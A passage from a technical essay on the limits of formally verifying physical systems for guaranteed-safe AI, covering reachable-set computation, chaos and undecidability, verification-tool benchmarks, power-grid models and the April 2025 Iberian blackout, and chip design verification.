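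Effects don't add up like this in nonlinear systems. A common approach is to replace the true equations with linear ones near the current set and add a margin for the error. But the margin grows roughly with the square of the set's width. If a set of width 0.01 needs a margin of 0.0001, or 1 percent of its width, then a set of width 0.5 needs a margin of 0.25, or half its width. Adding the margin makes the set wider, so the next margin has to be larger.

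Boxes and zonotopes tend to accumulate padding, and Taylor models keep it under control for longer. A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small interval for whatever the polynomial misses. Because it records which starting state leads where, it doesn't fill in corners the system can't reach, as a box would. *TERA* (2026), a free software framework for reachability analysis, uses Taylor models for this reason. However, Taylor models can grow very large. A general polynomial of degree 4 has 1,001 terms with 10 variables and about 4.6 million with 100, and the model needs one such polynomial for every variable.

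### What chaos leaves provable

In a chaotic system the true reachable set spreads out, so better shapes can't prevent it. But a set can spread out and still stay away from danger. The simplest example is a one-line model in which *x* starts between 0 and 1:

*x*(next) = 4*x*(1 − *x*).

Errors in *x* double at each step on average, so someone who knows the starting value to one part in a million knows almost nothing about *x* after about twenty steps. Yet whenever *x* is between 0 and 1, so is the next value, 4*x*(1 − *x*), which gives a one-line proof that the specification "*x* never exceeds 1" holds forever. For a typical starting value, "*x* never exceeds 0.9" has no proof because it is false. In the long run *x* is above 0.9 about a fifth of the time, and this fraction is predictable because it is the same for almost every starting value. Chaos does rule out a proof, given realistic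 data, about whether *x* will be above 0.9 at step 50.

The same is true of the most famous chaotic system. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a drastically simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

d*x*/d*t* = 10(*y* − *x*)
d*y*/d*t* = *x*(28 − *z*) − *y*
d*z*/d*t* = *xy* − (8/3)*z*.

The Lorenz system's Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9 at the standard parameters, so small errors double about every 0.77 units of time. But algebra shows that 28*x*² + 10*y*² + 10(*z* − 56)² falls whenever the state is outside a bounded region, so every trajectory must eventually enter a region of limited size and stay there.

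Lorenz's computer drew trajectories that loop around one centre and then another, in no regular order, on a butterfly-shaped set now known as the Lorenz attractor. For decades nobody could prove that exact solutions of his equations behave this way. The computer rounded its numbers, and chaos magnifies rounding errors, so the exact solutions might all have eventually settled into a regular cycle. The mathematician Steve Smale put the question on his list of problems for the twenty-first century.

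Warwick Tucker answered it in 1999 with a proof that relies on reachable sets. Trajectories on the attractor keep crossing the horizontal plane *z* = 27. Tucker covered the relevant part of that plane with small rectangles, and for each one a computer calculated a region certain to contain the next crossing, rounding outwards to allow for numerical error. All of these regions lay inside the area covered by the rectangles, so trajectories that start there keep returning to it. The computer also checked that neighbouring trajectories separate enough on each loop to rule out a stable cycle. Trajectories passing very close to the point (0, 0, 0) can take arbitrarily long to return, so Tucker analysed those by hand. He also proved that the attractor survives small changes to the coefficients, so the result doesn't depend on knowing their exact values.

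Tucker's proof avoided long predictions. Each calculation followed the system for a single loop, during which errors grow only a little, and the conclusion extended to all future time because each loop ends where another can begin. In 2018 Fabian Immler repeated the computations with a solver that he had proved correct in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. So people can verify a strong statement about a chaotic system to the highest standard available. But this took years of expert work for a system with three variables, and the result can't be used to predict which half of the butterfly the state will be on far in the future.

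Conserved quantities can also give permanent guarantees, as energy does for the weight on a spring. The spring isn't chaotic, but the same argument works for a double pendulum, which often is. Suppose the pendulum has two equal weights of mass *m* on light rods of length *l*, one hanging from the other. Turning the lower rod upside down requires at least 2*mgl* more energy than the pendulum has when hanging at rest, where *g* is the strength of gravity. If the pendulum has less extra energy than that, the lower rod can never point straight up, however erratically the pendulum swings.

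When such an argument is available, it can be far faster than computing reachable sets. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared verification tools on a model of a chemical reaction in which three concentrations always add up to 1. Four tools that compute reachable sets showed that the sum stays almost constant, taking between 25 and 6,432 seconds depending on the tool and the reaction rates. KeYmaera X, which works on the equations symbolically, proved in 0.2 seconds that the sum stays exactly constant for all reaction rates and all time.

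A barrier certificate is a more flexible version of the same idea. It is a function that is negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never goes from negative to positive along any trajectory. The tool PRoTECT found one for a seven-variable model of enzyme activity in 4.4 seconds. That certificate proves the model is safe forever, whereas the reachable-set tools covered only 20 units of time. But a suitable function doesn't always exist in a form that anyone can find.

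Engineers can also change the system so that errors stop growing. Suppose a machine's deviation *x* from its intended position doubles at every step. A controller can add a push *u*, and there is also a disturbance *d* of at most 1 millimetre:

*x*(next) = 2*x* + *u* + *d*.

Without control, a deviation of 1 millimetre grows to more than a kilometre in twenty steps, even with no disturbances. If a sensor measures the deviation to within 1 millimetre and *u* is set to −2 times its reading, the next deviation is twice the sensor's error plus the disturbance, so it is at most 3 millimetres. The same proof applies to every later step, so the guarantee lasts as long as the equipment works. Fighter aircraft such as the F-16 depend on this kind of feedback because their designers deliberately made them unstable to improve their agility.

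Feedback works only if the sensor supplies information at least as fast as the instability destroys it, which in this case is one bit per step. The controller also has to be strong enough. If it can push by at most 100 millimetres, any larger deviation will keep growing whatever the controller does. So in a system that people can control, unlike the weather, the speed of measurement and correction matters most, and a large Lyapunov exponent is fatal only if they can't keep up.

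### Questions that no algorithm can answer

Chaos limits prediction because starting data are imperfect, but some systems can't always be predicted even from perfect data. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop. If a physical system can imitate every program, an algorithm that could always tell whether the system will reach a given region could also tell whether any program stops. No such algorithm can exist, so whether the system will reach a given region is undecidable.

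Cristopher Moore showed in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990) that a single moving particle can be such a system. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Moore stored the tape in the digits of two coordinates, one for the part to the right of the machine's current position and the other for the part to the left. To move along the tape by one symbol, the system stretches one coordinate, squeezes the other and transfers a digit between them. A particle moving in a suitable three-dimensional force field can do this. Even given the particle's exact starting position, no general method can determine whether it will ever enter a given region.

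Undecidability also appears in hybrid systems, such as a tank with a valve, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1995), by Thomas Henzinger and colleagues, gives an algorithm for systems in which each variable changes at a rate within a fixed range and is reset whenever a switch changes that range. Slightly relaxing these conditions makes the problem undecidable. The water tower violates the second condition because closing the valve changes how fast the water level moves without resetting it. According to Chen and Sankaranarayanan, the problem is already undecidable for three variables whose speeds are constant within each region but change from region to region.

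Fluids can compute too. In 2021, Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda and colleagues constructed a steady flow of a frictionless fluid in which the path of a drifting particle can imitate any Turing machine. Their first flow was in a specially curved three-dimensional space. They later found one in ordinary flat space, though it has infinite energy, and in 2025 Miranda and other colleagues constructed flows with viscosity in certain curved spaces. The mathematicians designed these flows to compute, so the results are not evidence that everyday flows, such as water in a pipe, do the same.

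For engineering, the most important limitation of these theorems is that they show only that no single algorithm works for every member of a class of systems. Many members, including the water tower, are still easy. Advocates of provably safe systems make the same point when critics bring up Turing's result. They reply that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design software they know how to verify. That seems right for a machine that engineers are free to design, but it is much less reassuring for a river or a living cell, which the verifier has to take as it is.

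### What noise and tolerance change

The position of Moore's particle must have infinitely many meaningful digits. In a box one metre wide, each binary digit halves the region where the particle can be, so after 33 digits the region is about as wide as an atom. A real particle used in this way would store about 33 binary digits per coordinate, which is too little memory to imitate every program, and heat and vibration would scramble many of those digits.

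Eugene Asarin and Ahmed Bouajjani turned this intuition into a theorem in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems* (2001). They added small errors to the motion of several kinds of system and called a system robust if small enough errors don't change which states it can reach. They proved that reachability is decidable for robust systems. But if a system isn't robust, it can still be undecidable which states it can reach under every level of noise, however small.

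Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke took a more practical approach in 2012 by allowing some tolerance in the answer. The user picks a small number δ, and the algorithm replies either that the unsafe states are definitely unreachable or that they would be reachable if the conditions of the problem were relaxed by δ. When a system is safe by less than δ, either reply is allowed. This tolerance makes the problem decidable for a very wide range of equations, as long as the variables and the time period are bounded.

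Suppose the water tower's limit is 9 metres and δ corresponds to one centimetre. The algorithm might reject a plan in which the water peaks at 8.995 metres, although the plan is technically safe. Few operators would mind, since they wouldn't want to run the tower that close to the limit anyway. So undecidability is mostly a theoretical concern for engineered systems with reasonable safety margins, but I'm much less sure that computing time is.

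 Gao and colleagues proved that with differential equations in the problem, the worst cases are PSPACE-complete, which means that every known algorithm for them can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. (The equations for power flow and for chemical reaction networks have hard cases of their own.)

The work of checking every combination of values grows exponentially with the number of variables. If we divide each variable's range into 100 cells, three variables give a million combinations, which a laptop can handle. Ten variables give 10²⁰, which would take a computer checking a billion per second about 3,000 years. Practical tools use much cleverer methods, all designed to limit this growth.

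### How large a system can current tools handle?

Developers of verification tools compare their tools every year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) covers linear systems, and the report by Geretti and colleagues covers nonlinear ones. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, took part in both categories, so its times give a rough comparison between the two.

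| System | Type | Variables | CORA's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block | Linear | 125,000 | 1,193 seconds |
| The same block on a finer grid | Linear | 1,000,000 | Not solved |
| Randomly generated system | Linear | 5,000 | 27 seconds |
| Enzyme activity, widest starting set | Nonlinear | 7 | 248 seconds |
| Car following a planned path | Nonlinear | 10 | 152 seconds |
| Small electrical test grid | Nonlinear | 42 | 299 seconds |

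The random systems are a particularly fair test because the developers couldn't tune their tools to systems they hadn't seen. Linear tools can sometimes handle much larger systems than the table suggests. Chen and Sankaranarayanan mention an analysis of linear systems with more than a billion variables. It relied on each variable depending directly on only a few others, and on the starting states and the specification involving only part of the system. The specification in the heat problem likewise concerns only the temperature at the centre of the block.

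The electrical grid was by far the largest nonlinear problem, with 15 variables that follow differential equations and 27 that other equations tie to them. Of six tools, only CORA finished it. Another, DynIbex, completed half a second of the required five.

The number of variables is only a rough guide to difficulty, and much of a system's apparent difficulty evidently depends on the choice of method. One problem had two linked oscillators, four variables and an uncertain coupling strength. CORA took 571 seconds to solve it, and had to split the starting set into 13 pieces and use an extra trick to stop the padding from growing out of control. JuliaReach, which uses Taylor models, needed 0.4 seconds, and a third tool couldn't finish in a reasonable time. Uncertainty about the starting state also matters. When the organisers made the starting set for the enzyme model ten times wider, DynIbex's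 final range for one variable became about 200 times wider and its computing time rose from 12 seconds to half an hour. JuliaReach's range grew only tenfold, with no increase in time.

The number of variables doesn't explain all of the difficulty. A linear problem about two gears sliding into mesh has only four continuous variables, yet Althoff and colleagues restrict it to very small starting sets. The gears mesh at once from some positions but collide several times first from others, so a slightly larger set soon contains many different sequences of collisions.

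These times also leave out the work of producing a certificate that others can audit, which guaranteed-safe AI requires. A reachable set is only as trustworthy as the program that computed it, unless somebody has verified the program, as Immler did with his solver. KeYmaera X can instead produce a proof that a small, trusted program checks. For a simplified version of the two oscillators, its proof took 54 million steps and covered 0.1 of the required 7 units of time. The developers describe this feature as an early preview, so the number of steps will probably fall a great deal, but it gives some idea of how much more work it takes to certify an answer than to compute it.

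Special structure can make large nonlinear systems easier to verify. In a monotone system, raising any starting value never lowers any later one, so a verifier can follow only the trajectories from the lowest and highest corners of the starting box, and all others stay between them. Chen and Sankaranarayanan give traffic networks as an example. They also describe methods that split systems with hundreds of variables into smaller parts, but these rely on the parts being loosely connected.

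If a neural network controls the system, the verifier also has to account for the network's decisions. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on four tools applied to 12 problems of this kind. A gatekeeper avoids some of this work because it checks only the proposed plan, but it has to finish the check before the action is due.

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that conservatively overapproximates the relevant effects, but only "if feasible", and they also accept a sound upper limit on the probability of harm. For nonlinear systems without helpful structure, current methods can compute full reachable sets for perhaps a few dozen variables. The competition's test grid has 14 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect), while planners' models of the grid that serves eastern North America have tens of thousands.

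## Why do power grids behave differently from their models?

Every day, planners simulate grids with tens of thousands of buses, and the simulations are usually good, though they prove nothing. The laws of electricity are old and exact, and companies designed and built nearly every part of a grid, which helps explain why Dalrymple listed power dispatch as a suitable early application. But over the past decade, planning studies have failed to predict a series of large disturbances, for reasons that have little to do with circuit theory. After Spain and Portugal lost all power in April 2025, an expert panel studied the event for ten months and still couldn't fully account for it with its models.

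### What the equations get right

Gustav Kirchhoff published the basic laws of circuits in 1845. The current flowing into any junction equals the current flowing out, and the voltages around any closed loop add up to zero. In an alternating-current grid, the voltage at each bus rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, so engineers describe it by its size *V* and an angle δ, which measures how far the bus is ahead of a common clock. Kirchhoff's laws then give the power-flow equations. For a line without resistance, the power flowing from bus 1 to bus 2 is

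*P* = (*V*₁*V*₂/*X*) × sin(δ₁ − δ₂),

where *X* measures how strongly the line opposes alternating current. Power flows from the bus that is ahead to the bus that is behind, and the line carries the most when the difference is 90 degrees.

A conventional generator adds motion to this picture, because it contains a heavy rotor that a turbine keeps spinning. If the turbine supplies more power than the grid takes, the rotor speeds up and its angle moves ahead. Engineers call the resulting equation the swing equation. Take one generator, connected without losses to a grid so strong that the generator can't disturb it. Let the turbine supply 0.5 units of power and let the connection carry at most 1. With ω for the speed at which δ changes, *M* for the rotor's inertia and *D* for damping,

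*M* × dω/d*t* = 0.5 − sin δ − *D*ω.

The forces balance where sin δ is 0.5, which happens at 30 and 150 degrees. A small push dies away at 30 degrees, but at 150 degrees a small push forward makes the generator run ahead of the grid and lose synchronism.

Now define an energy, with angles in radians:

*E* = ½*M*ω² − 0.5 × (δ − π/6) − (cos δ − cos(π/6)).

The first term is kinetic energy, and the other two are like the height of a ball in a valley. *E* is zero when the generator rests at 30 degrees. Differentiating *E* and substituting the swing equation gives d*E*/d*t* = −*D*ω², so *E* never rises. The lowest way out of the valley is at 150 degrees, where *E* is √3 − π/3, or about 0.685. If a disturbance leaves the generator between about −39 and 150 degrees with *E* below 0.685, the generator can't leave the valley, and damping brings it back to 30 degrees.

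Suppose lightning causes a short circuit next to the generator, so the generator can't deliver any power. The grid runs at 50 hertz, and the rotor stores enough energy to supply the generator's rated power for four seconds, a typical figure. If circuit breakers clear the fault after 0.1 seconds, the angle has reached about 36 degrees and *E* is about 0.05, so the generator is safe by a wide margin. If they take 0.3 seconds, *E* is almost at the barrier. If they take 0.35 seconds, *E* is about 1.0, and the generator loses synchronism unless damping is strong. The engineer doesn't have to simulate what happens after the breakers open, and the proof covers every fault that leaves the generator in the same range.

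### Losses, loops and proofs

The same argument works for any number of generators as long as the lines between them have no resistance. Real lines have resistance, which breaks the argument. If forces come from an energy function, the force on generator 1 must respond to a change in δ₂ exactly as the force on generator 2 responds to a change in δ₁. The sine terms of a lossless line meet this condition. Resistance adds a term proportional to cos(δ₁ − δ₂) at both ends of the line, and for that term the two responses have opposite signs. The work done then depends on the route the angles take, so no energy function can produce these forces.

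N. Narasimhamurthi showed in 1984 that the natural ways of extending the energy function for lossless networks fail when lines have losses, and Hsiao-Dong Chiang showed in 1989 that no general energy function of this kind exists for networks with losses. A particular network can still have a function that serves the same purpose. In 2013 Marian Anghel, Federico Milano and Antonis Papachristodoulou used a computer search to construct such functions for models of two or three generators with losses. But each network needs a new function, and the search gets much harder as the network grows.

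A verifier may not even know whether a suitable operating state exists. A lossless line can carry half its maximum power at a voltage-angle difference of either 30 or 150 degrees, and in a network with loops, the differences around each loop must be consistent. Daniel Bienstock and Abhinav Verma proved that deciding whether a network can meet its demands within its limits is strongly NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Real grids are rarely among the hard cases. Control rooms solve the power-flow equations in seconds, usually by starting from the last solution. This gives operators the one good state they need, but a proof may have to rule out every bad state.

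Matthias Althoff applied reachable sets to power systems in 2014, splitting the grid into parts to save computation, but demonstrated the method only on small test networks. The 14-bus grid in the 2026 tool competition is no larger. For learned controllers, Wenqi Cui, Yan Jiang and Baosen Zhang avoided computing reachable sets in 2022 by restricting a neural network so that its output always opposes a deviation in frequency. Assuming lossless lines, they used an energy function to prove that the grid stays stable near its operating point, whatever the neural network learns within that restriction.

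All of this limits what anyone can prove about a grid whose equations are known. Increasingly, they aren't.

### Software in place of rotors

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which an inverter converts to alternating current for the grid. Most modern wind turbines also connect through power electronics. Software, rather than the mass of a rotor, determines how an inverter responds to the grid. It measures the grid's voltage thousands of times a second, calculates how much current to inject, and disconnects the plant if a measurement crosses a protection setting. Two solar farms with identical panels can therefore respond in opposite ways to the same dip in voltage.

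Equipment manufacturers own their code, and for detailed studies they often supply a compiled model that planners can run but not read. This is fine for simulation, but tools that compute reachable sets need the equations.

On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in California caused short circuits on transmission lines, and the grid lost about 1,200 megawatts (MW) of solar power. Investigators found that inverters accounting for some 700 MW had calculated the grid's frequency from a briefly distorted voltage wave. They shut down at once because the result was below 57 hertz, although the actual frequency had hardly moved from 60 hertz. No study of the grid's physics would have predicted these shutdowns, because the low frequency existed only in the inverters' calculations.

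The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, has since analysed ten such disturbances. Their combined loss was nearly 15,000 MW, about two-thirds of it between 2020 and 2024. To find out why studies had missed them, NERC (2025) asked the owners of large inverter-based plants for their equipment settings. So few owners replied that NERC had to extend its deadline by two months, and many said they needed the manufacturer or a consultant to look up basic information about their own plants. For 150 plants, NERC then compared the settings that owners reported from the field with those in the owners' submitted model files and in the planners' model of the whole interconnected grid.

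| Setting | Field matches owner's model file | Field matches grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to frequency at all | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 30% |
| Strength of response to low frequency | 41% | 46% |
| Voltage at which low-voltage mode starts | 38% | 27% |
| Voltage at which high-voltage mode starts | 52% | 37% |

The grid-wide model matched the low-voltage setting that owners reported for barely a quarter of plants. This setting affects how much current a plant injects during a fault, which is when planners most need the model. Some of the owner-reported values may also be wrong, and a mismatch in one setting won't always change how a plant behaves. NERC also found that owners had set about two-thirds of protection settings more tightly than the equipment required, so plants disconnect in conditions their equipment could have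 withstood.

NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry* (May 2025) put the total loss since 2016 at more than 15,000 MW. Existing planning processes had not predicted the major events, and NERC could not replicate them afterwards in its own studies. The failure to replicate them is worse. Planners might miss an event because nobody thought to study that fault, but investigators who know exactly which fault occurred and still can't reproduce what followed must have the wrong model.

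The alert also told owners to make sure that firmware updates don't reset control settings to factory defaults. After such a reset, a previously correct proof about a plant may no longer hold, even though nobody has changed the panels, the wires or the model. The alert required companies to report what they were doing, but there was no penalty for ignoring its advice.

Large loads have started to cause the same trouble. In July 2024 a faulty 230-kilovolt line in Virginia produced six voltage dips within 82 seconds, and about 1,500 MW of data centres switched to their own backup power. NERC's review found that some of the centres' power supplies count dips and, after three in a minute, stay on backup until somebody reconnects them by hand. A model that treats a data centre as an ordinary load, which returns when the voltage recovers, will fail to predict this however good the rest of the model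 is.

### The afternoon of 28 April 2025

Unlike any of the ten American disturbances, the Iberian one led to a widespread blackout, through a mechanism that involved both old and new equipment. ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate it, which published a 472-page final report in March 2026.

The blackout was a voltage problem, and therefore a reactive power problem. Reactive power, measured in megavars, flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment, delivering no energy on average. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the local voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Transmission lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and supply it when lightly loaded.

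Conventional generators can adjust their reactive power as the voltage changes. Spanish rules instead had most wind and solar plants keep their reactive power in a fixed ratio to the real power they produced. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate that a plant at a typical setting absorbs about 0.2 megavars for each megawatt it generates. If plants cut their output by 500 MW, they absorb about 100 megavars less, and the voltage rises. Their reactive power doesn't respond to this rise, so the rule does nothing to bring the voltage back down.

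Grid operators follow a planning rule called N-1, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single line, transformer or generator. According to the trade site Digital Substation, all the operators' coordination calculations showed that the system was N-1 secure on the morning of the Iberian blackout. Bialek (2026) points out in *Iberian blackout* that only ten conventional plants were providing continuous voltage control, fewer than usual, and that few of them were in the south, where the solar power was. Voltage has to be controlled locally, so a generator in Galicia can do little to control the voltage in Granada.

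At 12:03 power flows began to oscillate 0.63 times a second, and they continued to do so for about five minutes. The panel attributed this to a converter, while Bialek blames malfunctioning controls at a solar plant that nobody has named publicly. At 12:19 a slower oscillation followed, in which Iberia's grid swung against eastern Europe's about once every five seconds. Engineers know this type of oscillation well, and the Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure by reconnecting transmission lines, reducing exports to France, and changing the control mode of a direct-current link. Operators in Spain also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations.

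The oscillations stopped, but the reconnected lines supplied reactive power, the missing reactors absorbed none of it, and the lower exports left other lines lightly loaded. Each action made sense as a response to the oscillations, but together they made it easy for the voltage to rise.

From 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in 48 seconds. Another 208 MW of small wind and solar plants reduced output or disconnected, partly for unknown reasons, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). Demand on the local networks rose by 317 MW, in part because rooftop solar systems were switching off as the voltage climbed.

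At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation, which had been absorbing 165 megavars. The voltage on the transmission side, which operators were monitoring, was 417.9 kV, below even the stricter European limit of 420 kV. But the transformer's ratio was fixed, and the voltage on its other side was higher relative to its normal value. The protective relay measured the voltage on that side and detected an overvoltage.

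The loss of 165 megavars of absorption raised the voltage further. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) reports that 727 MW of generation disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and another 928 MW across five provinces within about two seconds. At 12:33:19 Iberia began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. Automatic schemes disconnected customers, as they should when a grid is short of generation, but this left the lines lightly loaded and pushed the voltage even higher. Two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France opened, and by 12:33:29 Spain and Portugal had lost power.

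### What the models left out

The standard software for checking N-1 calculates the steady flows and transmission voltages after each possible loss. As Albustami and Taha point out, it doesn't include the relay settings inside a power plant. An engineer using it could therefore have predicted the transmission voltage at Granada perfectly and still judged the situation safe. Engineers had also written far more about voltage collapse than about runaway voltage rises, which Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez (2026) treat as a separate phenomenon in *The overvoltage-driven blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on 28th April 2025*.

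The overvoltage in Spain's 2025 blackout did not meet the official definition of an incident. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reprints part of the panel's report, mentions that Spain's voltage was more than 10 percent too high for 16 seconds, whereas the European incident scale counts an overvoltage only after 30. The earlier oscillations violated no criterion either. A proof that the grid met a safety specification based on those criteria would therefore have allowed most of the events that led to the blackout.

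Companies still dispute what the conventional generators should have contributed. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, maintained that it had scheduled enough plants to control the voltage, but that some failed to do what the rules required. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), funded by the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, observes that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled that day than on any other in 2025. A generator had dropped out the night before and nobody had replaced it. The panel's findings support part of each complaint. Several large generators matched their required reactive power less than 75 percent of the time that morning. But the rules set no response time, and the operator checked compliance only afterwards, from 12 samples an hour. A model that assumed the generators responded as required would therefore have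 been wrong by an amount that nobody was measuring at the time.

Even once it knew all this, the panel could reproduce the event only in part. The voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kilovolts in about a minute, but the panel's static models reproduce only 3 to 4 kilovolts of that rise. High-resolution measuring devices were too sparse to reconstruct the oscillations fully. When the panel published its factual report in October 2025, it still didn't know why two of the important trips had happened, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. The panel's simulations did support the conclusions that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade and that more spinning inertia would not have kept Iberia in step with Europe.

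Albustami and Taha tried to reproduce the mechanism on a synthetic grid of 2,000 buses. They added renewable plants with fixed ratios, three of them copied from Granada and Badajoz, and repeated the operators' actions. A few plants disconnected in some of the 57 simulations, but the grid never collapsed. They then made ten groups of changes to bring the grid closer to Spain's condition, such as removing conventional generators, adding surplus reactive power and greatly weakening the links to neighbouring areas. After these changes, the same kind of output reduction set off a cascade, and the area separated from the rest of the grid 4.1 seconds after the first plant tripped.

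The order of events in the model resembles the real one, but the details differ. The model's voltage rises too slowly, the first plant to disconnect represents one near Seville, and generation then drops faster than it did in Spain. Albustami and Taha took many of their changes from the panel's figures, but they also knew what outcome they were looking for. Their simulations are good evidence that the proposed mechanism is enough to bring down a large grid, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the events of that minute.

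### A certificate that depends on a relay setting

More encouragingly, the paper also gives a method for certifying that a given event won't set off this kind of cascade. For each event, such as the loss of a plant, the method calculates an upper bound on the voltage at every relay over the next second and compares it with the relay's setting. Because it checks only these bounds instead of computing a full reachable set, it works on a model of the British transmission grid with more than 2,200 buses, far more than general reachability tools can handle.

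Albustami and Taha tested the method against detailed simulations of 185 events on four networks. It flagged all 55 events that caused further plants to trip within a second in the simulations. It certified 122 events, none of which caused a trip in that time. Only five harmless events set off false alarms. The time limit matters, because one event that passed a two-second check tripped four plants shortly after the two seconds ended. The certificates apply to simplified linear equations, and the simulations came from the same underlying models, so the test can't show whether those models match a real grid.

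The method certified fewer events when it had less information. With slightly imperfect measurements at the relays, it could still certify 110 events. When it had to calculate the relay voltages from the transformer's ratio and the plant's measured output, the number fell to 61. Without the output measurements, it fell to zero. Allowing for an error in the relay settings of 1 percent of normal voltage either way also eliminated every certificate in two of the networks and all but one in a third.

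This guarantee is vacuous because data is missing. The method is correct not to certify what the data can't support, but on a grid with records like those NERC found, it would certify almost nothing. The rules don't provide a safe assumption either. Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the trips in Spain broke the applicable requirements, so a model built on the reasonable assumption that plants stay connected up to the voltage the rules specify would have been unsound just when it was needed.

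### Why the lights usually stay on

Blackouts are rare despite the flaws in grid models. Mainland Spain had never lost its whole grid before, and the longest that any region waited for power, sixteen hours, is about 0.01 percent of twenty years. Operators compensate for the models' flaws by keeping spare capacity, taking new measurements every few seconds, and correcting errors before they grow. An engineer could reasonably say that a grid needs good margins and fast feedback much more than a perfect model.

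I think this is right about ordinary days, and it also explains much of what happened on 28 April. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age, which left a margin of zero or 5 kilovolts. Feedback was also slow because operators had to switch the shunt reactors by hand. When the final rise began, only about 58 percent of reactor capacity was in use. In Albustami and Taha's simulated collapse, letting the renewable plants respond to voltage kept them all from tripping. Portugal already required this of its plants and had no voltage problem until Spain's reached it.

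But margins work best against errors that are small or unrelated, and N-1 is less effective when one failure makes the next more likely. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes another example, which began when a broken wire took out a 400-kilovolt line. N-1 covers that sort of loss, but generation in part of the system then fell unexpectedly, and within minutes other lines were overloading.

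A good record under human operators is weaker evidence of how the grid will behave under an AI, which may run it in ways no operator has tried. On 28 April, operators put the Spanish grid into a state they didn't understand just by following the established procedure against oscillations.

### Physics, data or software?

The circuit laws held throughout the Iberian blackout, and the dangerous feedback is simple enough to check by hand. When generators produced less power, they absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage. Mathematical obstacles such as losses and NP-hardness would limit a verifier even if it had perfect records, but neither they nor any failure of physical law caused this blackout or the American ones.

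Spain mostly lacked data, such as transformer ratios, relay thresholds and generator output, that somebody could have recorded and shared. Rooftop solar is harder because there are so many small systems, and neither the grid operator nor the local networks could monitor them. That is still a problem of cost and access, which better metering would reduce.

Hidden software accounts for the first oscillation and many of the North American losses. More measurements help only up to a point, because a plant can behave well for years before a fault triggers an untested branch of its code. But code is already a formal object, so if manufacturers gave verifiers access to it, along with proof of which version each plant was running, the software could become one of the easier parts of a grid to verify formally. Manufacturers have commercial reasons to keep it secret, however.

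Morão (2026) argues in *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* that the root cause was institutional, because regulation kept renewable plants from using capabilities they already had. The fixed ratio fits this argument because the law required it. It also gave planners a very simple equation to model. Since the blackout, Spain has begun to authorise renewable plants to control voltage, which should make the grid considerably safer. For the plants that take part, however, planners will have to replace that equation with a model of each plant's control software, and they will need to know its settings.

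## Why can a chip design be proved correct but not its fabrication?

Chip companies routinely prove theorems about a processor's logic, but they develop the fabrication process largely by trial and error. The same laws of physics govern both. Designers made the logic easy to model by using only a small part of what silicon can do, and nobody has found a similar simplification for fabrication.

### How silicon comes to behave digitally

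A transistor is an analogue device. The current through it varies smoothly with voltage and temperature, and depends on where individual impurity atoms lie. Designers use two conventions to hide this variation.

The first convention sets which voltages count as 0 and 1. Suppose a chip runs at 0.7 volts. Every logic gate must treat an input below 0.25 volts as a 0 and an input above 0.45 volts as a 1, and must keep its own output below 0.05 volts or above 0.65. Interference can then shift the voltage on a wire by almost 0.2 volts without changing what the next gate reads, and that gate's output will be back within the tighter limits. Errors therefore don't build up, however many gates a signal passes through.

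The second convention is that storage elements read their inputs only when a clock ticks, so voltages can vary freely between ticks as long as they settle before the next one. If a signal passes through at most 20 gates, and each gate takes at most 10 picoseconds, the signal settles within 200 picoseconds. With a clock that ticks every 250 picoseconds, storage elements therefore read the signal only after it has settled.

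Under these conventions, a list of 0s and 1s at each tick is a sound abstraction of a huge number of electrons. The conventions hold only if the factory can make gates that meet them, so the manufacturer publishes design rules, such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between wires. Software checks a finished layout against thousands of these rules. The manufacturer also supplies a library of ready-made gates and specifies their delays at high and low temperatures and for silicon that turns out slow or fast.

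Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, cites design rules as evidence that engineers can simplify a complicated physical world until they can reason about it. In 1994 a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly, because a table inside it lacked five entries. The error cost Intel $475 million, and the company then invested heavily in formal verification. Testing can't rule out such errors, because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs of double-precision numbers, and checking a billion pairs per second would take 10²² years. In 2023 engineers reported proving a double-precision divider correct in seven and a half hours of computer time.

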